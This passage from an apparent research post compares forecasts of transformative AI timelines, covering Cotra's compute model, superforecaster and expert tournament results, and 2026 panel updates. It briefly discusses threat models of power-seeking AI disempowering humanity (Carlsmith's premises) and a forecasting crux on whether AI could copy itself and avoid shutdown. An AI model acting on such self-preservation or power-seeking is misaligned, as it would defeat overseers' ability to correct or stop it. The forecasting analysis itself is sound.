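Both exercises keep the amount of compute needed for TAI fixed. Kokotajlo called the comparison "a nice exercise, to practice for the real deal", but objected that this input is by far the most important and the most subjective. He wrote that if he kept Cotra's other inputs and used a distribution for this one that he found reasonable, the median was about 2030. A more extreme distribution than Cotra's could make the date arbitrarily late.

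Hadshar agreed that the distribution was more subjective and mattered more to the result, but replied that the other inputs still mattered for some people. For someone who accepts Cotra's distribution, the tournament forecasts move the median from about 2050 to about 2090. Hadshar thought they might make a negligible difference for Kokotajlo.

A worked example suggests that they would matter even to him. Cotra's inputs give a median of about 2030 if the requirement is roughly 10²⁹ FLOP, which a developer could afford by 2029 at the corrected price of compute. With the superforecasters' inputs, the same requirement becomes affordable in 2037, or in 2040 if algorithms can improve at most a hundredfold. Those dates are about a decade later, but still much earlier than any of the superforecasters' median dates. If the requirement is 10²⁷ FLOP, even the superforecasters' inputs give about 2030,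 which supports Hadshar's caveat that these inputs are consistent with very short timelines if the requirement is low enough.

The range of plausible requirements is wide enough to support Kokotajlo's main point. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, the combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and Cotra spent most of her time on it. She considered effective horizons from one second of experience to several years plausible. That uncertainty alone changes the requirement by a factor of about 100 million, far more than the 150-fold difference between Cotra's starting point and the superforecasters'.

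The effect of this uncertainty on the forecast date depends on how fast effective compute grows. The short- and long-horizon medians differ by seven orders of magnitude. Growing by that much would take 25 years with Cotra's 2020 inputs, 46 years with the superforecasters' inputs, and seven years at the 10.7-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured for recent years. This helps to reconcile Kokotajlo with Alexander, who argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the choice of horizon hardly matters compared with the rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander's argument holds when effective compute grows quickly. At the growth rates the superforecasters expected, the compute requirement can move the date by about half a century, so leaving it out of the tournament was a serious gap.

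It is also easier to assume a low requirement than to justify one. In a later exchange, a critic said that the same spreadsheet could give 2030 or 2050, and asked Kokotajlo why he did not admit that his intuition came first. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, not the other way round, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. The objection applies equally to Cotra's distribution and to any higher one that a sceptic might prefer.

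Another commenter pointed out that the inputs and the compute requirement are not independent. Forecasters who agreed with Kokotajlo that TAI needed relatively little compute would probably also have forecast higher spending, since developers would see TAI as achievable. Sceptics about deep learning had a reason to forecast low spending, so some of the years that Hadshar's exercises attribute to spending may come from doubts about premise 1.

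## What resolved questions and later debate show about the reasons

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, a total that appears to count each date in a question separately. The Forecasting Research Institute compared those answers with the forecasts. Four of the results measure AI performance, three on benchmarks and one at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual result.

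| Test | What it involves | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-level performance by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But better language models raised all four scores together, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. They probably favour the experts by something like three to one.

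*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median superforecaster expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). That was about ten years earlier than the median superforecaster expected and five years earlier than the median expert did.

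The superforecasters' error on the mathematics question is a poor guide to how far off their date for advanced AI might be. Subtracting the same ten years from 2060 gives 2050, but shortening the whole 38-year wait in the same proportion gives about 2031. Correcting the experts' 2046 for their own error gives 2041 or about 2031, depending on the method. Mathematics also has clear standards of correctness, which suit it to reinforcement learning, and few of the skills that a two-hour Turing test might probe have such standards.

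The results count most against the argument that recent progress had come from solving the easier problems, and against the related one that the last few per cent would take most of the work. In mathematics, AI went on to much harder problems. In August and September 2025, soon after the olympiad result, FRI surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public whom it questions repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics. The median expert said 60% by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

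### Accuracy outside AI

Superforecasters did worse on AI but were about as accurate as domain experts overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Expecting slow change made superforecasters less accurate than experts about AI but more accurate about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

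Expecting little change is usually a good habit. Individual forecasters failed to beat even an algorithm that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Each group's median was more accurate by roughly one standard deviation, but still did not beat extrapolating the trend. So the superforecasters' caution about AI may have come less from knowledge of deep learning than from a habit that works in most fields.

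The near-term errors do not show that superforecasters are wrong about the distant future. FRI found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks, and none that was statistically significant. That finding is about risk, so it does not show whether people who forecast well over three years also give better dates for AGI, which would be hard to tell from the few AI questions that have resolved.

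The benchmarks also don't test the superforecasters' doubts about economic transformation. The outcomes for spending and chip prices are relevant to premise 2, and the test scores to premises 1 and 3, but someone who expected all these results could still have given survey TAI a 3.75% chance by 2070. Some questions that resolve in 2030 are more relevant to premise 4. They cover how many people in rich countries will be in the labour force and what share of US GDP will come from software and information services.

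### The four tests for advanced AI

As of late 2026, no developer has announced a single system that passes all four tests in question 44. Current models can pass two of them.

The best models already score well on MMLU, which has questions from many fields. They should also be able to solve the interview-level programming problems in APPS, since METR has found that they can complete some software tasks that take skilled people more than a day. Developers now have little reason to run APPS because harder programming tests are more informative.

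The two-hour adversarial Turing test is more difficult. A judge with two hours can look for the uneven weaknesses that Mollick describes, and can also identify a system by its knowledge, because no person knows so much about so many subjects. For a model to pass, its developer would have to train it to hide some of its abilities and pretend to be human, which few customers want.

The *Montezuma's Revenge* test measures how quickly a system learns, and it is the only one of the four tests that measures anything like the efficient learning Cotra's 2020 forecast required. To pass, a general model would have to learn an unfamiliar game within 100 hours of play. No developer has publicly shown a model that does this and also passes the other tests.

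Neither of the remaining tests has much commercial value, so the official date for advanced AI could fall years after developers could have built it. One XPT team had predicted this problem for the Atari game. The delay would make the superforecasters' date look more accurate than their judgement of AI was. Still, 2060 would be right only if failure on these two tests continued for another 34 years, and the superforecasters gave about a 5% chance that a system would pass all four tests before 2035.

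Metaculus users are forecasting a harder version of AGI that also requires robotic skill. In March 2026, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was September 2032, about eight years earlier than the estimate when the XPT closed. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog reported that it was February 2033 on September 4. The forecast therefore moved slightly later during very fast progress, which suggests that users see the remaining obstacles in the parts of the question that better language models do little to help with.

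### What longer debate changed

One XPT participant, commenting on *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023), thought that most superforecasters had not engaged with the arguments in any depth. The participant recalled barely any arguing, at least in one subgroup. If so, the superforecasters might have changed their minds after a proper debate.

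FRI arranged a debate in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field and were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of this second group.

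Before the debate, FRI asked the sceptics to read essays by Karnofsky. Most of them also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarize each other's views and then look for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their estimates of the risk. FRI and the participants came up with about 250 cruxes. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours, and the median member of the concerned group for 31.

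The two groups' forecasts changed very little. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

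They also largely agreed that very capable AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group's median was 88%. The two groups could still disagree widely about 2040 and 2080, but these answers are hard to reconcile with the view that AI research is a dead end.

The groups disagreed much more about what would happen afterwards. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the primary force that determines the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics thus expected at least 350 years to pass between AI outperforming people at nearly all cognitive work and AI taking over that role.

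The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. Some expected a "long tail" of tasks to still need people after AI could do most cognitive work, and some thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to cause severe harm. Slow change and the long tail are reasons to doubt premise 4, since they allow powerful AI to exist for a long time without transforming the world. Both are consistent with the survey answers of the superforecasters, who rated AGI more than three times as likely as a year of extreme growth.

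The groups also disagreed about how likely AI systems were to develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. These disputes reflected a difference in method. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were useful for forecasting. Cotra's model is an argument of that kind, so some superforecasters may have discounted it without rejecting any particular premise.

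Many superforecasters in the tournament also made forecasts on subjects they knew little about. One sceptic in the collaboration admitted that a question about chip prices was "completely outside of my area of expertise". Another relied on crude estimates of current trends.

None of the cruxes for 2030 was expected to settle much of the disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Progress in many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were not strong cruxes.

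*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a separate FRI study, explains why superforecasters could be badly surprised by AI progress without becoming much more worried. Eight superforecasters estimated how much various events would change their view of extinction risk. On a scale where 100% means as informative as learning whether AI causes extinction, large-scale deaths caused by AI scored 6.34%, a machine passing a well-known Turing test bet scored 0.27%, and AI matching human intelligence scored 0.14%. Milestones like the last two should still affect forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

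### A less sceptical group of superforecasters

In September 2022, while the XPT was still running, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, asked 21 superforecasters to review a report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy on whether AI systems that seek power might permanently disempower humanity. The report's first premise is that by 2070 it will be possible and financially feasible to build what he calls APS systems. Other superforecasters joined later, and everyone had a last chance to revise their forecasts in May 2023. Their final median for this premise was 80%, compared with Carlsmith's own estimate of 65%.

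This is compatible with the 13% that superforecasters gave survey AGI by 2070, because the targets are very different. EA Crux Project's *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument* expands APS as advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Such a system outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, makes plans, and understands what it could gain from power over people. Survey AGI has to replace human labour fully and cheaply, while an APS system only has to be feasible to build.

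Good Judgment also asked about AGI directly. The table compares the answers with the XPT forecasts of whether Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

| AGI by | Good Judgment, May 2023 | XPT superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2043 | 12% | 14%* |
| 2070 | 40% | 42%* |
| 2100 | 60% | 75% |

*\* Interpolated between the answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100.*

The two sets of forecasts are very close until 2070, even though Good Judgment collected its final answers after the release of GPT-4. This makes it more likely that the survey's 13% was low because of its strict definition, and that the Bostrom figures are a fair guide to what superforecasters thought about AGI in general. But some people may have taken part in both projects, so the agreement is not fully independent evidence.

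Carlsmith notes that 80% for APS systems and 40% for AGI are technically compatible, but is unsure whether the definitions justify so large a gap. Individual forecasts for APS systems from September 2022 ranged from 5% to about 92%, with nine of the 21 superforecasters at 80% or more and five at 20% or less. The ten whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts had a median of 75%, compared with 60% for the other 11. A median for superforecasters can therefore hide strong disagreement about how likely powerful AI is.

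Most of the group's disagreement with Carlsmith was about later steps in the argument. Assuming the earlier premises were true, superforecasters gave a 25% chance that power-seeking AI would cause very large damage, compared with his 65%. If it did, they gave a 5% chance that this would grow into the disempowerment of nearly everyone, compared with his 40%. Like the sceptics in FRI's collaboration, they found powerful AI much more plausible than its most drastic consequences. Carlsmith lowered his own estimates only slightly in response, because the written reviews did not persuade him and superforecasters have a weaker record on such distant questions.

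### How superforecasters had changed their forecasts by 2026

The most recent evidence comes from the eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Their median year, assuming that happened, was 2047.

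2047 is not their median for AGI, because the date depends on that condition. Multiplying 80% by one half gives about a 40% chance by 2047, so their median would be somewhat later, probably in the 2050s. The XPT superforecasters' answers about Bostrom reach 40% in about 2068, so superforecasters' timelines appear to have shortened by roughly 20 years. Part of the shift could be due to the definition, which leaves out physical work and states exactly what a system must do.

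Superforecasters are also no longer more sceptical than experts. The panel's experts gave the same 80% chance of AGI by 2100, but their median year was 2050, later than the superforecasters'. In the XPT, the experts' median for advanced AI was 14 years earlier than the superforecasters'. The reversal does not necessarily mean that superforecasters changed their views more than experts did, because LEAP's experts are a different mix of people, including many economists and policy researchers.

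In mid-2025 and again in 2026, FRI asked LEAP participants how AI would rank by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the journalist Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, about twice the experts' rise from 7.86 to 8.06. In 2025, superforecasters most often thought AI would probably be a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, but by 2026 they most often chose "technology of the century".

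On average, superforecasters now gave about a 31% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. This seems hard to reconcile with FRI's study of economists, in which the typical superforecaster predicted near-normal economic growth. One explanation is that the 31% is an average, which a minority with very high forecasts can raise, while the growth figures are medians.

Superforecasters' near-term forecasts may still be too low. They expected the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. METR had already measured a length of 3 hours and 6 minutes when the survey closed.

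FRI's summary of the eighth wave reports these changes without linking them to particular arguments, but individual explanations give some idea of the reasons. One panellist in the first wave reasoned that if METR's trend held, by 2030 AI would be able to do software tasks that take people weeks or months. The panellist was still extrapolating from the past, but from seven years of measured progress rather than 75 years of failed predictions.

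In 2025 Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster, thought language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting because they did not seem good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. By August 2026 they were solving important open problems in mathematics, and de Neufville (2026) dropped this objection in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. He also reports FRI's finding that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on FRI's ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has an interest in their success. Forecasting is still a useful example because it depends on judgement and the answers often take months to arrive.

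Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that FRI's blog post on the fifth wave of the panel left out important nuance that was in the full report.

The question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 had a more serious problem. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that even the slow scenario described AI well beyond what existed in 2025, and that respondents had no option for less progress. One of the report's authors replied that FRI had asked which scenario matched best, so the slow one also covered anything slower, but agreed that FRI should have made this clear when it published the results.

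The critic also noticed that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but had reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. A panellist who sees a 51% chance of an unmistakable leap in AI, and otherwise expects almost no progress, could reasonably answer close to 100% for the rapid scenario, because the most likely result is that nearly everyone chooses it. FRI corrected the wording, and *Introducing LEAP* notes that the report now says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

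FRI's study of economists used the same three scenarios, so the lack of an option for less progress also affects the 12.6% that superforecasters gave the rapid scenario. The panel's 2026 question about AGI also depends on a vote, but FRI asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, so the 80% can be read as a probability.
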